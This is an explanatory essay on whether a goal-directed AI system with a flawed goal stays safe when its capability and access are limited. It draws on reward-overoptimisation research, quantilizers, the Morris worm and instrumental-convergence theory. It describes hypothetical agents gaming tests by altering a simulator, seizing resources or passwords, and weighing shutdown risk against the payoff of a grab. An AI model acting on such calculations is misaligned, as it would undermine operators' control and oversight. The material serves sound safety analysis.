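# Is a goal-directed AI system safe when its capability and reach are limited?

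## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Developers seldom write a goal down directly. They train a system on rewards, examples or human ratings, and it may learn a goal that only resembles the one they intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a boat race in which developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

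The boat harmed nobody because the system could only steer, and only inside a game. Cases like this lend support to the common claim that a goal-directed system with a wrong goal does little harm as long as it is weak and can affect little. The claim has practical appeal because it suggests how to prevent harm when control over a system's objectives is unreliable. Carlsmith divides the means of preventing harm into control over a system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. If the first is unreliable, preventing harm depends on the other two.

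### Three claims in one sentence

The reassurance runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them may be worth nothing for the others.

*The system is too weak.* On this version of the claim, the system could not do serious harm anywhere, whatever access it had. For example, a program that can only play chess could not make a payment even if it were connected to a bank's payment system. Because the claim is about the system itself, it still holds if the system's surroundings change. It fails if testers underestimated the system's abilities or if somebody improves them.

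*Its access is too narrow.* The system may be able to do harm, for instance by breaking into other computers, but it runs on a machine with no network connection. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work and keeps him away from the company bank account. The arrangement still depends on Bob's abilities, because if he were better at hacking, he might get into the account without the employer knowing. Any claim about narrow access therefore includes the claim that the system is not capable of getting past the barrier.

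*The system has little, and will stay that way.* A system may have a budget of fifty dollars and run as a single copy today. Those limits can be relied on over time only if the system does not use what it has to gain more, and nobody else gives it more. Carlsmith doubts that we can safely assume either. Systems that learn or remember during use may pick up abilities their designers did not foresee, and developers have strong incentives to scale up their best systems, so a safety strategy that relies on a system's weakness can stop working.

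If a laboratory's tests show that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, the laboratory has evidence for the first claim. Those tests don't show what customers will connect the model to or how many copies they will run next year.

### Goals, capability, scope and reach

A *goal-directed system* selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires. Systems can be more or less goal-directed. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, describes a range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The last system approximates a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes. No physical system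 can do the computation this would require, so real systems can at most approximate one.

Carlsmith draws a line partway along the spectrum of goal-directedness, at "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans to pursue objectives, based on models of the world. AlphaZero, a program that plans its moves in board games, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request but has no objective in writing it.

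How goal-directed a system is affects its safety, separately from how skilled it is. Grace describes systems that reliably push towards an outcome in familiar conditions but never search for new routes to it. A wrong goal in such a system should produce fewer surprises than the same goal in a planner. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) places language models well away from the maximising end of the range, because they learned by imitating human text. It also warns that newer reasoning models go through a second stage of training, which rewards correct answers rather than imitation and may push them back towards that end. A system's goal-directedness therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and can't be inferred from a label such as "language model" alone.

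*Capability* means what a system can accomplish when it tries, given a stated set of tools, time and computing power. These conditions must be stated because the same model can do more with a web browser than without one. *Deployment scope* is the access that operators grant a system: its tools, permissions, budget, users, running time and number of copies. *Effective reach* is what the system can affect, including through access nobody meant to grant. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read one shared folder, and an employee has left a file of passwords there. The assistant's scope is one folder, but its reach may extend to every account those passwords open.

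*Resources* are things useful to a system for many purposes, above all money, computing power, access and more copies of itself. This is close to Carlsmith's definition of power, which is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. *Resource accumulation* means gaining resources in a form the system can use to gain more.

### What an AI agent consists of

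Most of the systems at issue today are AI agents built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which determine how it responds. Developers store the weights as a file and normally leave them unchanged while the model is in use. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

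A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers put a *harness* around it, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The tools might include a browser, an e-mail account, a payment card or direct control of a computer. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This continues until the task is done or the budget runs out.

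Much of a system's deployment scope therefore depends on harness settings, such as which commands the software will carry out and under whose permissions. Capability also depends on the harness, because better tools or a better memory can make a system more capable without anyone retraining the model.

All of this needs computing power, which people still often measure in H100s, although Nvidia has released faster processors since it introduced the H100 for data centres in 2022. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the numerical precision common in AI work. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s are needed just to hold it in memory. Somebody or something has to find processors for a copied file of weights before the model can run.

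### The Morris worm

A simple program can have a long reach, as an incident in 1988 showed. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. The program spread by exploiting flaws in common software, guessing weak passwords, and using settings that let one computer accept logins from another without a password. GAO (1989), the audit office of the United States Congress, dates the first reports from several sites to nine that evening. By early the next morning, the program was on thousands of machines and had disrupted most of the country's major research centres. Specialists, most of them at universities, had cleared it from most sites by the evening of 4 November.

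The worm could not plan and followed routines that its author had fixed in advance. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis by members of the team that took the program apart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), list obvious opportunities that it missed. For example, it did not try to find administrators' accounts on the machines it had entered. They also found that the program often failed to detect whether a copy of itself was already running on a machine. Copies piled up, the machines slowed down, and the worm spread much faster than its author had expected. Much of the disruption came from this programming mistake, which is evidence against treating incompetence as a form of safety.

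No one had granted the program access to those thousands of machines either. Its reach came largely from the state of the network. GAO cites an estimate that about three-quarters of the attached computers ran some version of Unix, and it found that some sites paid little attention to passwords. The worm's reach was also limited because it ran on only two families of computer.

The number of machines the Morris worm entered is uncertain. The usual figure is 6,000, a tenth of the internet, which Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* recently repeated. According to Eichin and Rochlis, staff at MIT told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had entered perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's own 2,000. The percentage was "a pure guess", and it was then extrapolated to the whole network. GAO found no official estimate, and pointed out that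 other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. It quotes a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent.

However, Eichin and Rochlis record a message from Stanford that week, which reported that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on that campus and gave a figure of about 2,500. If that was right, the Harvard range looks low. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, says only "thousands of machines". The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 2 to 10 per cent, but even 2 per cent is a notable share for one student's program.

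The worm could enter other computers and copy itself, and those were the only abilities that mattered. Low general intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The claim that a weak system is safe has to name the particular abilities the system lacks, and those have to be the abilities that matter where it runs.

The case has limits as evidence about AI. The worm caused no lasting damage, but it cost computing and staff time that the Harvard researcher valued at between $100,000 and $10 million. Experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files, or altered information unnoticed for weeks, so the lack of lasting damage reflects its author's choices more than the limits of its abilities. But the worm was barely goal-directed. It hid itself with a few fixed tricks and could not adapt once people understood them. Carlsmith similarly contrasts computer viruses, which spread,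 with agents that would intelligently resist removal. The worm was also small enough to run on the ordinary machines it entered, while a large language model needs processors that most computers do not have.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known treatment of limiting an AI's capability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about systems far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom distinguished methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its goals. The limiting methods include boxing, which confines a system and narrows its channels to the outside world, and stunting, which restricts its intellect or the information it receives. Boxing corresponds fairly closely to the claim about narrow access, and stunting to the claim about weakness. Bostrom regarded such limits as temporary and auxiliary. He thought stunting was particularly difficult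 because too little would leave a system dangerous and too much would make it useless.

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe applies only to systems that meet three conditions. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* has the meaning given above. *Strategic awareness* means that the models a system plans with can predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, fails the last condition because it models only the board.

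Carlsmith argues in six steps that systems meeting all three conditions could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. The argument does not cover a system that lacks any one of the conditions.

A system that is not advanced in Carlsmith's sense may still be unsafe. He says that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he allows many smaller systems working together to count as one advanced system. He does give real support to the claim that limited systems are safe. People can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system, which will also find it harder to get and keep power. He adds that systems which do not seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but that this harm is easier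 to limit because they stay within the power they already have. This is about the most careful version of the claim in the literature, but it holds only if the system does not seek more power than it has, and more resources would help it towards almost any goal.

### What the reassurance leaves open

Anyone who relies on the reassurance has several questions to settle, and they arise in a definite order.

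1. Why should a weaker optimiser of a wrong goal do less damage in the first place?
2. If it does do less with what it has, when would it gain by taking more?
3. How could anyone show that a system is unable to cause a given harm? Developers have begun to write inability arguments, structured cases that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried, and these are only as good as the tests behind them.
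4. How can one measure what a system is able to affect, both in theory and in the deployments that companies actually run?
5. How often do systems reach further than their operators allowed, and have any of them come away with money, computing power or access?
6. When a system does make a small gain of this kind, does the gain grow or does it die out?

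## Why a weaker optimiser of a wrong goal should do less damage

The main theoretical reason to expect less harm from a weak system is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Exam results, for example, may be a fair guide to what pupils know. But if a government starts to pay schools by their results, teachers can raise them by drilling pupils for the exam, and the results become a worse guide.

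The objective of an AI system is usually a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what people want. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for outcomes that score well on its objective. Under light pressure, a system mostly ends up with ordinary outcomes, where the proxy tends to agree with what people want, but heavy pressure leads it to unusual outcomes, where the two can differ. A weaker optimiser should therefore do less damage with the same wrong goal.

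How much less damage a weaker optimiser does depends on how the proxy is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case where the proxy score equals the true value plus independent random noise. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true value. Harder selection then raises the true value by less than the proxy score, but still raises it, so a weak optimiser would be no safer than a strong one. For harder optimisation to cause harm, the proxy has to get worse as the system moves away from familiar cases. For example, longer answers may be better in all the examples that a proxy learned from, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

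### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can write only some of them into a system's objective. The person wants more of every attribute, but all of them draw on shared resources, and once those are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Omitted attributes don't count towards the objective, so the system keeps cutting them to make room for the others. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

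Their example is a service that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the objective. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention.

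Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective keeps improving until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the omitted attributes have fallen to zero. By then the total is 14.1, well below where it started.

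Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers include in the goal. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

The theorem describes the end of the process and doesn't give a safe amount of optimisation. Another result in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that low skill alone doesn't guarantee safety. If people know nothing about how a system improves its objective, the only running time they can be sure is safe is zero, because the system might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. A clumsy optimiser could do this as easily as a powerful one. To guarantee some benefit at the start, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume an efficient system, which takes from omitted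 attributes only what it turns into gains elsewhere, and an objective made up of the attributes people currently care about most. For the benefit to continue, people must be able to update the objective, and the system must change the world slowly enough for them to react.

### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these models against a *reward model*, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the score from the 6-billion-weight model, which they treated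 as the true score.

They applied pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n selection* draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases they measured the distance *d* from the starting model. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Two formulas fitted the gain in true score:

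- best-of-*n* selection: *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *a* sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, round numbers chosen only to show the shape of the curve, the formula for best-of-*n* gives a gain of 0.9 at *d* = 1 and a peak of 2.5 at *d* = 5. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 10, and any further optimisation leaves people worse off than the starting model did. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers, whereas the largest experiment used 60,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and then falls, but more gradually. Its gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-*n*.

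Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. They also found that larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so their flaws did less damage.

Their finding on model size supports the reassurance less. A language model with 6 billion weights exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at nearly the same distance. Damage in this experiment depended on how far optimisation had pushed a model and hardly at all on the model's size. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small model optimised heavily is no safer than a larger one. They also warn that none of their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

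Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is another reason to doubt that small models are safe.

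*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted mix of an answer's true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the irrelevant feature is a confident tone. A plain answer with a true acceptability of 0.8 scores 0.56, while a confident one with a true acceptability of 0.6 scores 0.72. Training then favours the worse answer, and harder training favours it more. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked like a good predictor.

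### Danger from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the most direct recent support for the view that a weaker optimiser of a wrong goal does less damage. They argue that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and that simple or random behaviour is safe under the conditions of their model. They set the threshold for catastrophe between the performance of a system that acts without any information and that of a system that expertly maximises an arbitrary objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

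One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. Now suppose it is very capable, and its developers reward it for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The developers can forbid this trick once they know about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

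Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum on the information about people's wishes that an objective must contain before a fully capable agent can pursue it safely. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before reaching one the agent can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list needs about a million entries. The theorem unrealistically assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the requirement would still be far too large to meet.

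They call their result on weaker systems "Goldilocks' Law". If some harmless policies turn out better than others, then some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure improves on uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. This supports the idea that limited optimisation of a flawed goal can be useful as well as safe. But the theorem only proves that a suitable combination exists. Developers can't use it to work out how much pressure is right, or whether their existing proxy is suitable.

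The theory also assumes that uninformed behaviour does little harm. That is plausible for an untrained robot on a factory floor, but less so for a program that can issue commands to a live database, where a random command may delete something. The Morris worm was simple, but it is not quite a counterexample, because its author had built his knowledge of the network into it. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to systems whose weights stay fixed in use, such as most language models, because these systems may not be maximising any objective.

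### Quantilizers

If moderate optimisation pressure is safer, developers could deliberately build a system that optimises weakly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces such a design by Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers. She presented it at a workshop in 2016. Her example of the problem is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

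Taylor's design, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take, each with its usual frequency. It ranks these actions by how well they score on the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the trader, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base behaviour, however badly the designers chose the objective, provided that costs are never negative. If *q* = 0.01, for example, the quantilizer discards 99 per cent of the base behaviour and makes each action it keeps 100 times as likely as before, so the expected cost can be at most 100 times as high. Best-of-*n* selection has a similar guarantee, because drawing *n* answers makes any particular answer at most *n* times as likely to appear.

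Suppose the base behaviour has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one could be as high as one in ten. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous action is among the top-scoring 1 per cent.

The bound becomes useless if the base behaviour is risky. If the base behaviour has an expected harm of 0.02, the bound is 2, which is twice the harm of a certain disaster. Human behaviour may not be a safe enough base. For example, some traders commit fraud, and fraud may score very well on an objective that counts only money, so a quantilizer could select for it. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If the system selects afresh at each of two steps, a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base behaviour.

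Nobody has an established way to build a quantilizer, either. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training one an open problem.

### Sudden shifts as agents grow more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed objective. They wrote nine such objectives for four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's network, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

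In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the agents became more capable. This is direct experimental evidence that smaller networks can do less damage than larger ones with the same wrong goal. In the other four cases, the true score did not fall. In the Atari game, for instance, larger networks generally flew the plane better, and both the flawed and true scores improved.

The fall was sudden in four of the five harmful cases. One was a simulated highway where cars join from a side road and the agent controls some of the cars. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the objective rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the side road. Traffic on the main road no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey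 took much longer because some passengers never arrived.

A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. The flawed and true scores were positively correlated in most settings, so a good correlation did not rule out a later failure. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, in some cases no better than chance.

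These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that size hardly mattered. This may be because both of Gao's language models could already write fluent answers, and exploiting the proxy took no special skill. The highway agents had to learn everything from scratch, and a small network may have been unable to learn the exploit at all. If so, weakness protects people mainly against exploits that are hard to find, and only until the system becomes able to find them. People may not know in advance when that will happen.

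### Systems that err without pursuing anything

The theory so far assumes that a system pursues its goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined how well real failures fit this assumption. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias and variance. *Bias* is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, as a system with a stable wrong goal would. *Variance* is the scatter between attempts. They define *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

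Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about safety. In every setting, failures were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

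Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour improves. If bias accounts for 6 units of error and variance for 4, incoherence is 40 per cent. If bias then falls to 1 and variance stays the same, incoherence rises to 80 per cent. Yet total error has halved, and the system is no more erratic than before.

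Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That makes the most alarming version of the Goodhart argument less likely to apply to systems like these, but doesn't refute it. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the objectives behind those tasks had no serious flaws. Where an objective is badly wrong, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

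Low optimisation pressure offers little protection against a weak system that errs rather than schemes, because optimisation pressure doesn't cause the damage. A confused agent with permission to delete files can destroy a company's records even if doing so serves no goal. Making the agent less capable may even increase the risk, since the smaller models in these tests made more errors overall. But scattered errors are less likely than a plan to result in something that requires many correct steps in a row, such as breaking into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed.

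Repetition can reduce such errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging works only if the system can produce several answers before acting on any of them, and it can't undo a payment that has already gone out. How much harm an erratic system can do therefore depends mostly on its permissions, whether people can reverse its actions, and how many copies are making the same small mistakes, so narrow access is a better reason for confidence than limited capability.

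## When taking resources pays for a weak agent

A system that does little damage with the resources it has may still serve its goal better by taking more. The main reason to expect this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* lists self-preservation, preserving one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources as examples. An agent that designs medicines and one that trades shares could both use more money and computing power. The argument goes back to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, and Bostrom developed it under its present name in 2012. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's extreme example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to search for a proof of a famous mathematical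 conjecture.

Like Minsky's machine, a weak agent could make use of more computers. But nobody can stop Minsky's machine, whereas the weak agent's operators might catch it taking computers and shut it down. It therefore gains by taking them only if the likely benefit outweighs that risk.

### The cost of taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's *utility*, a number measuring how well the final outcome serves its goal, is the sum of the utilities of all the regions. The agent follows the plan that maximizes this sum.

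Suppose people live in a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and each of its actions returns at least the resources that went into that action. They prove three theorems about such plans.

1. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one equally good plan includes taking resources from the region. Indifference to a region therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it alone.
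2. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. Suppose four bits in one region don't affect the agent's score, but turning four zeros in another region into ones would raise it. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent's best plan is to burn all four bits in the first region and use the energy to flip the four zeros in the second.

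In these theorems, the agent loses nothing by taking resources. A "cheap lunch" never leaves it with fewer resources at any step, and actions always have the same effect, so no attempt can fail by bad luck. In the real world, an agent can lose a lot by taking resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent might leave people alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources. The agent wouldn't leave people alone just because more energy was available elsewhere, since it could take both. They doubt that the losses would deter a superintelligent system, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million.

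The difficulty of taking resources is a better defence against a weak agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people as long as trade was the easiest way to get their resources, and they think it reasonable to assume this would be so if the agent were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also say that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start taking resources instead. Working that out requires taking into account the chance that the agent would fail.

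### When a grab is worth the risk

Suppose that complying with its operators is worth *c* to an agent, a failed grab is worth *L*, and a successful one is worth *V*. If the grab succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. An agent that maximises *expected utility*, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, will attempt the grab if this is more than *c*. That is true when

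*p* > (*c* − *L*)/(*V* − *L*).

Suppose *c* = 10 and *L* = 0, so that an agent that fails loses everything. If the prize is worth 100, trying to take the resources is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the prize is worth 1,000, that threshold falls to 1 per cent. A weak agent is less likely to succeed, but a large enough prize can still make the attempt worthwhile.

These figures assume that 1,000 units are worth a hundred times as much to the agent as 10. If the agent values its holdings by their square root, 1,000 units are worth only ten times as much as 10, so a grab is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. The table gives this threshold for four kinds of agent, with *c* = 10 and *L* = 0 as before.

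| How the agent values its holdings | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 10% | 1% |
| By the square root of the amount | 32% | 10% |
| By the square of the amount | 1% | 0.01% |
| In proportion, but with no value beyond 12 units | 83% | 83% |

Two equally weak agents can therefore behave differently. An agent that has no use for more than 12 units has little reason to gamble the 10 it already gets. An agent whose utility is the square of its holdings puts much more value on very large amounts, so it will gamble on tiny chances of winning them. How well the threat of shutdown deters an agent depends on its weakness, its attitude to risk and the size of the prize.

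Grace gives reasons to expect that many goals won't justify a large gamble. A player who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become better at chess. Taking over the universe might help with almost any human goal if it took no effort, but it is so hard that people rarely have reason to consider it. However, smaller resources, such as a password or some extra computing time, may be easy for a weak agent to take and useful within the hour.

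The threshold also depends on how much the agent loses by failing. If the harness blocks a forbidden command but lets the agent carry on, the agent loses almost nothing. With *L* = 9 and a prize of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1 per cent. Weakness then makes attempts fail but does little to discourage the agent from trying.

Operators can also raise the threshold by making compliance worth more to the agent. With *L* = 0 and a prize of 1,000, increasing *c* from 10 to 50 raises the threshold from 1 to 5 per cent. Grace points out that the earnings from an AI system's work may go to its owners, which would make it harder for the system to build up power through honest work. But if the system's goal requires resources, not receiving those earnings also makes compliance worth less to it.

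Running many copies can weaken deterrence. Suppose 100 copies share a goal, hold 10 units each, and value their combined holdings at the square root of the total. One copy tries to take 1,000 units. If operators would shut down only that copy after a failure, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds about 1.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a lone agent, because the group risks only a hundredth of what it has. If operators would shut down all 100 copies, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent.

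In all these calculations, whether the agent tries to take resources depends on its own estimate of its chances, and a weak agent may estimate badly. If it believes it has a 5 per cent chance of success when the true figure is close to zero, it will make attempts that a better-informed agent would avoid.

### Predicting a choice without knowing the goal

Developers may not know what an agent's goal is. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) examines how much instrumental convergence can predict in that case. He models an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly chosen goal, with every outcome equally likely to be the one it favours. He defines power, which can be formalised in several ways, as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

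Suppose one option lets an agent do everything another would, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is then more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money and computing power come close to this because they help with almost any goal, although Tarsney admits that the comparison is quite idealised. Survival also fits, since a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all it could do if destroyed.

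Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining some possibilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and four are enough to show the idea.

Option A lets the agent rule out one of the four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it give one outcome a probability of one half, with the other three at one sixth each. If all but one of the outcomes would satisfy the agent, it is certain to succeed with A and has a five-in-six chance with B. If only one outcome would satisfy it, it has a one-in-three chance with A and a one-in-two chance with B. A is better in the first case and B in the second, so the choice depends on the agent's goal.

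A weak agent often has to risk the resources it has to gain more. Stealing money would open up some possibilities, but if its operators found out, the agent could lose access to the files and tools it already uses. Instrumental convergence alone doesn't determine which of these matters more. Tarsney shows that an agent will risk a bad outcome to gain power that widens its range in every direction if the risk is small enough, but for a weak agent the risk is often too large.

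Utility in Tarsney's model runs from 0 to 1. If a failed attempt to take resources leads to the worst outcome and a successful one to the best, an agent expects to gain by trying whenever its chance of success exceeds the utility of complying. An easily satisfied agent that gets 0.9 by complying needs a chance above 90 per cent, while an equally weak agent that is hard to satisfy and gets only 0.01 will try at any chance above 1 per cent.

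Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal better than almost any alternative. But today even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. If future AI agents face similar limits, convergence may be of little use in predicting how they will behave.

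The general argument for power-seeking is weaker for weak agents, which gives some support to the view that limited systems are safe. But it doesn't show that weak agents won't seek power. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power if it had a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing, which is the position of a weak agent.

### Why an agent might not take what would help it

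An agent may also have other goals that count against a grab. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal realization*: some means, such as money, would improve the chances of achieving many different goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

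Thorstad argues that the first claim doesn't establish the second, and that the second doesn't establish the third. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

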